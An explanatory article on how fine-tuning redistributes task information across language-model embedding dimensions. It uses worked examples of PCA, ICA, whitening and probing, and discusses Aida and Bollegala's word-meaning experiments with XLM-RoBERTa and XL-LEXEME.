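# How Fine-Tuning Redistributes Task Information Across the Dimensions of Language-Model Embeddings

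## What it means for information to sit in a few dimensions or in all of them

A language model represents a word, a sentence or a longer text as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has hundreds or thousands of entries in current models. Engineers often take a model already trained on a large body of general text and train it further on a narrower task, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the embeddings so that they carry information about the task that was absent before, or at least hard to extract. Researchers disagree about whether that information ends up in a handful of the numbers or in all of them.

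In *Investigating the Contextualised Word Embedding Dimensions*, Aida and Bollegala (2024) compared a model before and after fine-tuning on a task about word meaning. They concluded that the relevant information "gets distributed across all dimensions" in the fine-tuned version. They also found that a tenth of the axes did as well as the whole embedding after they rotated the coordinate system with principal component analysis (PCA), which lines the axes up with the variation in the data. Both findings can be true, mainly because the number of dimensions the information occupies depends on the choice of axes.

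### Embeddings of words and sentences

Suppose a very small model represents each sentence with three numbers. "I loved this film" becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), "A wonderful movie" becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), and "The train leaves at noon" becomes (−0.2, 0.9, −0.1). Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two film sentences score 0.98, while the first film sentence and the train sentence score −0.14. Training determines the three numbers and no engineer assigns them meanings, so the first number, for example, may not stand for anything a person would recognise.

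Older methods gave each word one fixed vector. A contextual word embedding changes with the sentence, so "plane" (an example from Aida and Bollegala) gets one vector in a sentence about geometry and another in a sentence about the President's aircraft. A sentence has as many vectors as it has words, or pieces of words, and one way to get a single sentence embedding is to average them. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe another way in *BERT*, the paper that introduced the Google model of the same name. BERT puts an artificial classification token, CLS for short, in front of every input, and the final vector at that position represents the whole text. That vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model and 1,024 in the larger.

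Much of the evidence on this question comes from BERT, which is old by 2026 standards, and its relatives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful context that the CLS vector discards. An experiment on CLS vectors can therefore show where information sits within that vector, but not what the rest of the network holds.

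### Pre-training and two kinds of fine-tuning

In pre-training, the general stage, Devlin and colleagues hid 15 percent of the tokens in about 3.3 billion words of text from books and Wikipedia and trained BERT to predict the hidden tokens. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence had followed another in the original text. Neither task required BERT to produce a good summary of a sentence, and they caution in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

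One kind of fine-tuning adds a classifier on top of the model. The new layer computes softmax(CWᵀ), where C is the CLS vector and W is a table of weights with one row per label. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in C, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For two labels, this adds 1,536 weights to a model of 110 million, and training adjusts both the new weights and the old ones. In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) froze BERT's pre-trained layers and trained only the classifier and an extra layer. Accuracy on a sentiment task was 78.4 percent, compared with 94.8 percent when all the weights were trained without the extra layer. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that fine-tuning mainly affects BERT's top layers and leaves linguistic information in place.

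The other kind is contrastive training, which *SimCSE* (2021) describes as pulling close neighbours in meaning together and pushing everything else apart. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, give a simple version that uses three sentences at a time: an anchor a, a sentence p that belongs with it and a sentence n that does not. Training minimises

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0),

where ‖a − p‖ is the distance between the embeddings of a and p. If p lies at distance 2 and n at distance 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. Once n is at least 1 further away than p, the penalty is zero and the triple exerts no more pull.

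A classifier can put large weights on a few coordinates of an embedding and ignore the rest, whereas a distance counts every coordinate equally, so large irrelevant variation distorts it. This is a reason to expect different results from the two, though the border between them is not sharp. Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned BERT by training a classifier on pairs of sentence embeddings, without triples, and measured how well cosine similarity tracked human ratings of similarity, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in rank. Without fine-tuning, BERT's CLS vector scored 29.19 and the average of its word vectors scored 54.81. Fine-tuning raised the score to 74.89.

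### Raw dimensions and directions

A raw dimension is one coordinate of the embedding as the model outputs it. A direction is any line through the embedding space, and a text's position along it is a weighted sum of coordinates, usually many of them. Every raw dimension is also a direction, with all the weight on a single coordinate.

The table illustrates a consequence of this using four imaginary reviews, each with a two-number embedding. The last two columns give the same points after the axes are rotated by 45 degrees.

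| Review | Raw dimension 1 | Raw dimension 2 | Rotated axis A | Rotated axis B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, short | 4 | −2 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Favourable, long | −2 | 4 | 1.41 | −4.24 |
| Unfavourable, short | 2 | −4 | −1.41 | 4.24 |
| Unfavourable, long | −4 | 2 | −1.41 | −4.24 |

On raw dimension 1, −4 is unfavourable, −2 favourable, 2 unfavourable and 4 favourable, so no single cut-off separates the two kinds of review. The same is true of raw dimension 2. But the two numbers add up to 2 for every favourable review and −2 for every unfavourable one. Axis A is that sum divided by √2 to keep the scale the same. After the rotation, the sign of the value on axis A shows whether a review is favourable, and axis B holds only the review's length.

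Turning the axes doesn't change the distance between any two points. The two favourable reviews, for example, are 8.49 apart both before and after the turn. The verdict takes up both dimensions under one choice of axes and only one dimension under the other, and both descriptions of the four points are correct. Aida and Bollegala's two findings differ in the same way.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of axes privileged when something in the architecture singles them out, such as a function that acts on each coordinate separately. The raw axes of word embeddings are not privileged in this sense, and neither are those of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) reads and adds to. In principle, one could rotate the residual stream's coordinates and rotate the weight matrices to match without changing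 what the model computes. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) makes this point and adds that training breaks this rotational symmetry in practice.

A raw dimension of a language model seems to mean only slightly more than an arbitrary direction does. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) took 12 language models and matched each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the raw axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The raw axes scored higher for every pair of models, so the difference is probably real, but the best rotation they could find did far better than either.

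### Four questions that need separate answers

A keep-only test measures performance using only some chosen dimensions or directions, which shows whether they suffice. A removal test deletes the chosen ones and measures performance with the rest, which shows whether they are needed. Neither result implies the other, though the two are easily confused. Papers also often conflate them with two other questions, whether a random selection would do as well and where the embeddings vary most.

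A hypothetical embedding has 100 raw dimensions and represents equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews. Ten dimensions carry the same signal, +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, so each has a variance of 1. The other ninety vary independently of one another and of whether the review is favourable, and each has a variance of 9.

Any one of the ten dimensions that hold a copy of the verdict is enough to recover it. None of them is necessary, because a classifier trained after any one copy, or any nine, has been deleted is as accurate as before. Accuracy falls only when all ten are deleted. A researcher who tests each dimension alone can therefore correctly report that a single dimension holds the verdict, while a colleague who deletes dimensions one at a time can correctly report that no single dimension is necessary.

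Whether a random subset suffices depends on its size. Fifty dimensions drawn at random will almost certainly include a copy (the chance of missing all ten is about 1 in 1,700), but five will include one only about 42 percent of the time. Surviving the loss of a random half is thus weak evidence that every dimension carries some of the information, since ninety of the hundred here carry none. Real embeddings are less tidy. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, found that performance fell by less than 10 percent after such a cut, and that correlation between dimensions did not explain why the drop was so small.

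Variance can rank the verdict last or first, depending on whether it is measured along the raw dimensions or along combinations of them. Measured along the raw dimensions, the ten copies of the verdict have the lowest variance, and together they account for only 10 of the embedding's 820 units, or about 1 percent. But the copies rise and fall together, so the one direction that combines them has a variance of 10, more than any other direction. If the variance of each of the ninety irrelevant dimensions rose from 9 to 16, the verdict's direction would fall behind ninety others, yet a classifier could still recover the verdict perfectly. The ranking can change this way because variance measures how much the embeddings differ from one another and is calculated without the labels.

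The rotation also changes the result of the removal test. It gathers the ten copies into one axis, so deleting that axis erases the verdict completely, even though any one of the ten raw dimensions can be deleted without losing it.

A further difficulty in real experiments is that nobody knows in advance which dimensions to keep. A vector of 768 numbers has 294,528 possible pairs and about 75 million triples, and for larger sets, searching every combination is infeasible. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) asked whether grammatical information in embeddings is "dispersed or focal". They added dimensions one at a time, always taking the one that helped most. About 35 of the 768 dimensions in a multilingual BERT were enough. This kind of search can miss a smaller set, or find one that looks good by luck. To guard against the second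 problem, they chose dimensions on one portion of the data and scored them on another.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, like many others, measured performance with a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method. Researchers run texts through a trained model, collect the vectors, and train a separate classifier to predict some property from them. If the classifier succeeds, the property can be decoded from the vectors.

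A probe's score has to be judged against a baseline. Belinkov asks what a score of 87.8 would mean. It could mean very little if always guessing the most common label scores nearly as well, or if a probe does about as well on a model with random weights. A flexible probe can also memorise, so one check is to train it again on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. The choice of probe can matter more than the choice of dimensions. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) reports cases where one probe, given dimensions in reverse order of importance, beat another using the dimensions its own ranking put first.

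More fundamentally, a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. In the example of the ten copies, if the model's output layer uses only the third copy, a probe trained on the seventh would still be perfectly accurate, but changing the seventh wouldn't affect the model's output. In experiments Belinkov describes, probes could similarly detect a property that was useless for the task the model had learned because it never varied in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing as one possible cause.

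Testing whether a model uses the information it encodes requires altering the vector and checking whether the output changes. Antverg and Belinkov did this and found that the dimensions that encode a grammatical property overlap with the ones the model uses for it but are not identical to them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent, since a different probe might have worked.

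### Why the location matters

Which methods make sense for interpreting a model depends on whether its raw dimensions are meaningful. De Varda and colleagues argue that if the dimensions were wholly arbitrary, studying them one by one would reveal no more than studying random directions. If they are partly meaningful, methods that use only the distances between embeddings will miss some information.

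The other reason is storage. One embedding from gte-Qwen2, a recent model, has 3,584 numbers of 32 bits each, or about 14 kilobytes, so an index of 100 million documents takes about 1.4 terabytes. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) kept fewer coordinates and stored each with fewer bits. Several models retained at least 99 percent of their classification score with embeddings that took up less than 0.1 percent of the original space. Retrieval scores fell much more, and gte-Qwen2 kept only about half of its score at that size.

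One of Kisako and colleagues' methods uses PCA to pick out the directions with the most variance, then applies a random rotation to even out the variance across coordinates. They do this because rounding every coordinate to a few bits works badly when a handful vary far more than the others. The rotation preserves all distances within the reduced space, so spreading the variance this way loses nothing before the coordinates are rounded.

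## How PCA and ICA change the axes of an embedding space

For the four imaginary reviews, rotating the axes by 45 degrees put the verdict on one axis, and plotting the points was enough to find that rotation. Finding useful axes for an embedding with 768 coordinates requires an algorithm. Two are common in this literature, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which chooses axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. Neither uses the task's labels. PCA only rotates the axes, while ICA also rescales them, which changes how far apart two texts are.

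### Principal component analysis, step by step

The input is a collection of embeddings, each a vector x of d numbers. The first step, centring, subtracts the average embedding μ from every x. This leaves the distance between any two texts unchanged, because the same vector is subtracted from both, but it changes their cosine similarity, sometimes by a lot. In the three-number model, "I loved this film" and "The train leaves at noon" had a similarity of −0.14. Subtracting the average embedding of the model's three sentences changes it to −0.99.

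The second step computes the d × d covariance matrix Σ. The entry in row i and column j is the average, over all texts, of centred coordinate i times centred coordinate j. The diagonal entries are therefore the variances of the raw dimensions. An off-diagonal entry is far from zero when two dimensions tend to move together or in opposite directions.

The third step finds the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions e that the matrix only scales, so that Σe = λe for some number λ, the eigenvalue. A covariance matrix always has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and each can be chosen to have length 1. Each eigenvalue is then the variance of the embeddings along its eigenvector, since that variance is eᵀΣe = λeᵀe = λ.

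The last step is to sort the eigenvectors from the largest λ to the smallest and stack them as the columns of a matrix E. A text's new coordinates are y = Eᵀ(x − μ). These coordinates are uncorrelated, and studies call the first k axes "the top k principal components".

The four reviews have the raw coordinates (4, −2), (−2, 4), (2, −4) and (−4, 2), which average to zero. Each raw dimension has variance 10, and the covariance between the two is −8. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, −1) gives (18, −18), and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), so these two directions are the eigenvectors, with variances 18 and 2. PCA therefore recovers the 45-degree rotation exactly, but its first component, with 90 percent of the variance, is the review's length, and its second is the verdict.

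Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, describes the same procedure as a search that first takes the direction of greatest variance, then repeatedly takes the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all those already chosen, until no dimensions remain. The embeddings form a cloud shaped roughly like an ellipsoid (a stretched ball), and *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) identifies the principal components with its axes. Keeping the top k components gives the k-dimensional reconstruction of the embeddings with the lowest average squared error, but this does not guarantee that those components preserve the information needed for any particular task.

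### Whitening, and the rotation that ICA adds

ICA treats the observed numbers as a mixture of hidden sources. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) uses the standard example of a room in which two microphones each record a blend of a voice and some music. The mixture is written x = As, where x holds the recordings, s the sources and A the unknown mixing weights. ICA tries to undo A from the recordings alone by assuming that the sources are independent of one another.

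Most implementations begin by whitening the data. After PCA, they divide each component by its standard deviation √λ, so that every axis has variance 1:

z = D^(−1/2)Eᵀ(x − μ),

where D is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. For the reviews, the length axis shrinks by a factor of 4.24 and the verdict axis by 1.41. The four points become (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square. The division requires that no eigenvalue be zero, so a sample needs more texts than the embedding has dimensions. An eigenvalue very close to zero is also a problem, because dividing by its square root magnifies whatever noise lies along that axis.

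There are infinitely many ways to whiten the same data. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that a matrix W whitens the data whenever WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, and that any rotation of one solution is another. For example, rotating the square of reviews by 45 degrees moves its corners to (√2, 0), (0, √2), (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2), but each axis still has variance 1 and the correlation between them is still zero. The paper compares five whitening methods, including the PCA version above and ZCA, which turns the rescaled axes back so that they stay as close as possible to the raw dimensions.

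The first position of the square is better, though, because a review's value on one axis is independent of its value on the other, with all four combinations occurring equally often. In the second, the axes are uncorrelated but still dependent, since a value of √2 on one axis means the value on the other is zero. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) summarizes this as "Whitening is only half ICA". The other half is choosing the rotation R that makes the values s = Rz as independent as possible.

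Whitening removes slightly more than half of the free parameters in the ICA search. An unrestricted 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 free entries. According to *FastICA with Learned Scores from the Empirical Characteristic Function* (2026), a search over m dimensions has only m(m − 1)/2 degrees of freedom after whitening, which is 294,528 for m = 768.

ICA chooses the rotation using a consequence of the central limit theorem: a sum of independent quantities tends to look more like a normal (Gaussian) distribution than the quantities themselves do. An axis that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than an axis that isolates one. The FastICA algorithm looks for the rotation whose axes are least Gaussian. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applies it to word and image embeddings. In that paper, FastICA scores an axis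 by averaging log cosh(s) over the data, where s is a data point's coordinate on the axis, subtracting the average that a Gaussian variable would give (about 0.3746), and squaring the difference.

In the first version of the square, every value is 1 or −1, so the average is 0.4338 and the score is 0.0035. In the turned version, the average is 0.3892 and the score is 0.0002. FastICA would return the first version, which has the verdict on one axis and the length on the other.

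The search itself proceeds by repeated correction. FastICA starts from some direction w of length 1 and computes

average of z·tanh(wᵀz) − w·average of (1 − tanh²(wᵀz)),

rescales the result to length 1, and uses it as the next w until the direction stops moving. It keeps the directions at right angles to one another in the whitened space. PCA has an exact solution, whereas this search can settle on a merely local optimum, as Shlens warns.

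ICA can also fail because of the data. If the embeddings were exactly Gaussian, the whitened data would have the same distribution in every direction, so all rotations would score equally and ICA's axes would be arbitrary. Yamagiwa and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method but did not encounter it with their embeddings, whose ICA axes were far from Gaussian.

The "independent" components that ICA finds may remain partly dependent, because real embeddings need not be a linear mixture of independent sources. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured this dependence by multiplying the squared values on two axes and averaging over all words. The result is 1 when the axes are independent. It was 1.93 for an axis led by words such as "dishes" and "sauce" and another led by "beer" and "ale",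 and 0.99 for the "dishes" axis and one led by "statesman" and "astronomer".

### Why ICA axes have no natural order

PCA ranks its components by variance, but ICA can't, because whitening gives every axis a variance of 1 and the later rotation preserves it. Independence doesn't determine the order or signs of the axes, since changing either leaves them just as independent. The variance of 1 is also a convention, because doubling a source and halving its mixing weights produces the same data.

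ICA does not rank its axes, so a study that selects the top 10 percent of them needs a separate rule for ordering them. Yamagiwa and colleagues use skewness, the average of s³, where s is the value of a text or word on an axis with mean 0 and variance 1. Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and large when a few texts or words have very high values and the rest are slightly below zero. They flip the sign of any axis with negative skewness, then sort the axes from highest skewness to lowest. Aida and Bollegala do the same and acknowledge in a footnote that this does not rank axes by importance.

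Sorting by skewness ranks axes higher when they encode rare properties. The four reviews are evenly split between favourable and unfavourable, so the verdict axis has a skewness of zero. The length axis does too, so sorting by skewness can't order the two. If only one review in ten were favourable, the skewness of the verdict axis would be 2.67. This sorting may be sensible for finding topics in a vocabulary, since only a small share of words concern any one topic, such as cooking, but in a task with two equally common labels it could put the one axis that matters near the bottom of the list. The result of a keep-only test on the top ICA axes therefore depends partly on the sorting rule.

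### What happens to distance

A comparison of PCA and ICA can also go wrong when the test measures distance. Turning the axes left the distances between the four reviews unchanged, and the same holds for PCA in any number of dimensions. With all d axes kept, the squared distance between two embeddings x and x′ is

‖y − y′‖² = (x − x′)ᵀEEᵀ(x − x′) = ‖x − x′‖².

The mean μ cancels in the subtraction. The columns of E have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the transpose of E is its inverse and EEᵀ is the identity matrix. Dropping components removes terms from a sum of squares, so it never increases distances.

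For whitened embeddings the calculation comes out differently:

‖z − z′‖² = (x − x′)ᵀED⁻¹Eᵀ(x − x′) = (x − x′)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x′).

The right-hand side is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap along each principal axis in units of the data's standard deviation along that axis. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) proves the same equivalence for a different whitening matrix. The equivalence holds for any W that meets the condition Kessy and colleagues give, WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, because ‖Wx − Wx′‖² then equals the expression above. It therefore also holds for ICA, which whitens the data and then rotates it.

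In the raw space, length dominates the distances between the reviews, so the short favourable review is 8.49 from the long favourable one and only 2.83 from the short unfavourable one. After whitening, both distances are exactly 2. Whitening helps here because the large variation it shrinks is irrelevant to the verdict, but it does harm when the task depends on the directions of largest variation.

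Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured the effect on real embeddings, though of images and captions. Before whitening, the top k of d directions contribute to the average squared length of a centred embedding in proportion to their variance. After whitening, every direction contributes equally, so the top k contribute k/d of the total. In one version of CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and captions in a common space, the top 95 of 768 directions contributed 66 percent of the squared length for images before whitening and 12 percent after it. Across the encoders they examined, the top directions' share fell from 66–69 percent to 9–27 percent. Distances between these whitened embeddings therefore depend mostly on directions in which the original embeddings varied little.

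A low score for ICA on a distance-based test may therefore come from the rescaling, even if the axes are excellent. Whitened PCA serves as a control. It has the same axes as plain PCA, in the same order, so any difference between the two comes from the rescaling. Comparing whitened PCA with ICA then shows the effect of the choice of axes and the rule for sorting them. When all axes are kept, whitened PCA and ICA give the same distances, apart from rounding, so any gap between ICA and plain PCA is due entirely to the rescaling.

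Published comparisons of PCA and ICA differ in how they handle rescaling. Yamagiwa and colleagues use "PCA" for a version that is already whitened, so the advantage they report for ICA can't come from the rescaling. Aida and Bollegala found ICA weaker than PCA on word meaning in the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. They judged pairs by Euclidean distance, and the main text of their paper reports no whitened control.

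### A worked example with 1,024 dimensions

To quantify these effects in a larger example, suppose an embedding has 1,024 raw dimensions and represents two equally common classes of text. Each text's embedding is its class average plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The two class averages are 6 apart along the direction u = (1, …, 1)/√1024, which gives every raw dimension the same weight. Since √1024 is 32, the averages differ by only 6/32, or 0.1875, on each raw dimension.

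The best classifier that uses all dimensions projects a text onto u and cuts halfway between the class averages. It errs when noise pushes a text more than 3 standard deviations towards the other class, which happens in about 0.13 percent of cases. With only k raw dimensions, the best classifier adds them up, which leaves a gap of 0.1875√k noise standard deviations.

| What the classifier keeps | Gap between classes, in noise standard deviations | Errors |
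|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 raw dimensions | 6.00 | 0.13% |
| Any 512 | 4.24 | 1.7% |
| Any 102 | 1.89 | 17% |
| Any 1 | 0.19 | 46% |
| First principal component only | 6.00 | 0.13% |

In the raw dimensions, the class information is spread evenly across all coordinates. No single coordinate predicts the class much better than chance, but a random half of them does nearly as well as the full set. PCA puts all of this information on one axis, u. The variance along u is 10, of which 1 comes from noise and 9 from the class averages, which lie 3 units on either side of their midpoint. Every direction perpendicular to u has variance 1, so PCA ranks u first, even though u accounts for less than 1 percent of the total variance of 1,033. This assumes that the covariance matrix is known exactly. If it were estimated from a limited number of texts, the first component would point slightly away from u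 and the error rate would be somewhat higher.

Many studies use no classifier and instead measure how well distance separates same-class pairs of texts from different-class pairs. Each distance cut-off gives a rate of correct detections and a rate of false alarms, and plotting these rates as the cut-off varies gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve (AUC) summarises performance over all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a random different-class pair is further apart than a random same-class pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

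The same embedding supports a nearly perfect classifier but does badly here. For two texts of the same class, the squared distance is the sum of 1,024 squared noise differences that average 2 each, so it averages about 2,048, with a standard deviation of about 90. For two texts of different classes, the average is higher by 6² = 36. Because this increase is small relative to the standard deviation, the AUC is only about 0.61. On the first component alone, two texts of the same class typically differ by about 1.4 and two of different classes by about 6, which raises the AUC to 0.997.

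| Components kept | AUC, plain PCA | AUC, PCA with whitening |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| First 102 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| All 1,024 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

Whitening divides the first component by √10 and leaves the others unchanged, since their variance is already 1. The 36 that distinguished the classes shrinks to 3.6 while the noise from the other 1,023 axes stays the same, so the AUC falls to 0.51. If only one axis is kept, rescaling doesn't change the AUC, because it multiplies every distance by the same factor. Rescaling doesn't hurt a linear classifier either, since adjusting the weights can undo it, unless training penalises large weights.

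ICA with all axes would score the same 0.51, even though it would find the class direction perfectly given enough data. The values along u form two humps and every other direction is Gaussian, so u is the only axis that ICA can identify. ICA's axes are therefore not the reason it scores 0.51 while PCA scores 0.61. Keeping only the top ICA axes might not help. The two humps are symmetrical, so the class axis has zero skewness, like all the noise axes, and its rank by skewness would depend on chance variation in the sample.

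### High variance need not mean task information

In the example, PCA succeeded because the class difference was the largest source of variation. As with the ten copies of the verdict, larger irrelevant variation would lower the class difference in the ranking. Suppose text length varies along one direction at right angles to u, with 30 times the variance of the noise. PCA ranks this direction first and u second. A classifier using only the first component can only guess, while one using the first two again makes 0.13 percent errors.

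Training can reverse the order. If the class averages lie a distance g apart, the variance along u is 1 + (g/2)², which exceeds 30 once g is greater than 2√29, or about 10.8. Suppose fine-tuning widens the gap from 6 to 12 and changes nothing else. The class direction now has variance 37 and becomes the first component, and a classifier restricted to that component goes from chance accuracy to almost no errors. Fine-tuning amplified a distinction that the embedding already made, since a classifier with access to all the dimensions was right 99.87 percent of the time beforehand.

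Using PCA to select dimensions assumes that large variance marks important structure, which Shlens calls "a strong, and sometimes, incorrect assumption". In word embeddings, for example, Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the top few principal axes encode word frequency, which is irrelevant to many questions about a word's meaning.

Raunak, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, tested the assumption for grammar. They used 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings, an older kind that gives each word one fixed vector, and reduced each word to its value on a single principal component. They averaged these values over the words of a sentence and trained a classifier on the result to predict either the depth of the sentence's syntactic tree (eight options) or the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree (twenty options). Single components averaged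 18.4 percent accuracy on tree depth, where chance is 12.5 percent, and 6.7 percent on phrase sequence, where chance is 5 percent. Accuracy showed no trend with a component's variance rank, and on both tasks the best single component was among the 100 with the least variance.

The position of the best component is weak evidence by itself. The scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points across components, so which of the 300 scored highest could easily be due to chance. Comparing larger groups is more informative. Raunak and colleagues divided the components of GloVe and two other sets of word embeddings, word2vec and fastText, into a top, middle and bottom hundred. In fastText, the top hundred accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance and the bottom hundred for 9.3 percent, yet the bottom hundred scored higher on one of the two syntactic tasks, 56.8 percent to 50.7.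 In GloVe, the top hundred scored higher on both tasks, but by less than two points.

Raunak and colleagues conclude that the syntactic information in a component is independent of its variance. That seems about right for syntax in these embeddings, but variance was still somewhat useful as a guide on other tasks. Across nine sentence-classification tasks and the three sets of embeddings, the top hundred components beat the bottom hundred in 25 of 27 comparisons, though often by small margins given the difference in variance. On film reviews, GloVe's top hundred held 53 percent of the variance and scored 70.7 percent, while its bottom hundred held 10 percent and scored 67.6. These are fixed word vectors that nobody had fine-tuned, so the results show that variance can be a poor guide to how much information a component carries, but not how often this happens in a fine-tuned language model.

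Ahnouch and Elaachak found a sharper separation when they used Mahalanobis distance to detect images unlike those in a reference collection. With DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and everyday photographs as the reference, the full distance had an AUC of 0.974 and the low-variance directions alone reached 0.973. The high-variance directions alone scored 0.167, far enough below 0.5 that a low distance, rather than a high one, was a sign of an unfamiliar image. Unfamiliar images tended to lie closer to the average along the directions in which familiar images varied most.

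## Rotation experiments on word meaning before and after fine-tuning

Aida and Bollegala applied PCA and ICA to the embeddings of a language model before and after fine-tuning, and tested how well each version detects changes in word meaning. The original model is XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, and the fine-tuned one is XL-LEXEME. Both produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the axes are about 51, 102, 205 and 512 axes. The first version of the paper covered only English, and the version published at the COLING conference in January 2025 included results for many more languages.

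### Two tests of word meaning

Each item in the Word-in-Context dataset (WiC) consists of a word, two sentences that contain it, and a label, which is True if the word means the same in both sentences and False otherwise. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (*WiC*, 2018) took the sentences from WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary, where lexicographers had already sorted them by sense. For example, the bed of a river and the bed someone sleeps in make a False pair. Aida and Bollegala give another False pair, which combines "He lived on a worldly plane" with a phrase about a plane graph. The plane graph phrase makes a True pair with one about two points on a plane.

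Because both sentences contain the same word, a model that gives each word one fixed vector can do no better than chance. The test set has 1,400 pairs, half of them True. People who labelled samples of it without a dictionary were right 80 percent of the time, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had already removed pairs whose senses were closely related in WordNet, and people were right on only 57 percent of a sample of the removed pairs. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) points out that WiC supplies no list of senses, so a model has to determine how fine a distinction counts as a difference in meaning. Aida and Bollegala use a cut-off on distance to decide this.

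SemEval-2020 Task 1, a benchmark from a shared competition, covers change in word meaning over time. The English part compares texts from 1810 to 1860 with texts from 1960 to 2010, with about 6.5 million words from each period. In *English Test Data for SemEval-2020 Task 1*, Schlechtweg, Dubossarsky and colleagues list 37 target words, each with a yes-or-no label for change and a score for its degree. One of the changed words is "plane", which tends to mean a flat surface in the earlier texts ("this is a horizontal plane") and usually means an aircraft in the later ones.

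Annotators rated pairs of a word's uses from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical), and the organisers derived both kinds of label from the network of ratings (Aida, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Semantic Change Detection via Usage Similarities*). Borderline words remain a problem. That paper gives "attack" as a stable word, whereas *SCDTour* (Aida and Bollegala, 2025) treats it as a changed one because it came to include heart attacks.

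### How XL-LEXEME learned to compare meanings

In *XL-LEXEME*, Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on three collections of WiC-style sentence pairs. By Aida and Bollegala's counts, these held more than 200,000 training pairs, many with one sentence in English and the other in another language. A pair of special tokens marks the target word in each sentence. The same network processes the two sentences separately, and the released model averages the final vectors of all the word pieces in a sentence. The resulting vector therefore represents the whole sentence, with the target word marked, rather than the word alone.

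Training is contrastive, with the penalty

ℓ = ½[y·δ² + (1 − y)·max(0, 0.5 − δ)²],

where δ is the cosine distance between the two vectors (1 minus their cosine similarity) and y is 1 for pairs with the same meaning and 0 for the rest. At a distance of 0.2, a same-meaning pair costs 0.02 and training pulls it closer together. A different-meaning pair at the same distance costs 0.045, and training pushes it apart until the distance reaches 0.5.

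The penalty depends only on the angle between two vectors, and rotating the coordinate system leaves every angle unchanged. The penalty therefore doesn't reward the model for putting meaning on particular raw dimensions. Other parts of training might still favour some dimensions, but one would expect this objective to produce a broad spread over the raw dimensions.

Cassotti and colleagues scored each word's change over time by sampling 200 sentences containing it from each period and averaging the distances between all 40,000 cross-period pairs. They then compared the resulting ranking of words with the human ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. XL-LEXEME scored 0.757 in English, 0.877 in German, 0.754 in Swedish and −0.056 in Latin. The best earlier English score in their comparison was 0.520. However, the English test has only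 37 words, which gives the 0.757 correlation a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.87, so small differences between methods on this benchmark mean very little.

Results on WiC-style tests are more modest. Aida and Bollegala's earlier *A Semantic Distance Metric Learning approach for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2024) reports XL-LEXEME accuracies from 57.9 to 78.4 percent on ten multilingual test sets, where guessing gives 50 percent. So when a few axes "match the full vector" on such tests, the accuracy they match is well short of perfect.

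### What happened when the axes were rotated

Aida and Bollegala first subtracted the two vectors for each WiC pair, which gives 1,024 differences, one per axis. If an axis encodes meaning, its difference should be near zero when the word means the same in both sentences and often further from zero when it does not. They plotted the differences for the raw dimensions, the PCA axes and the ICA axes, 50 axes at a time, with the True pairs in the upper half of each plot and the False pairs in the lower half.

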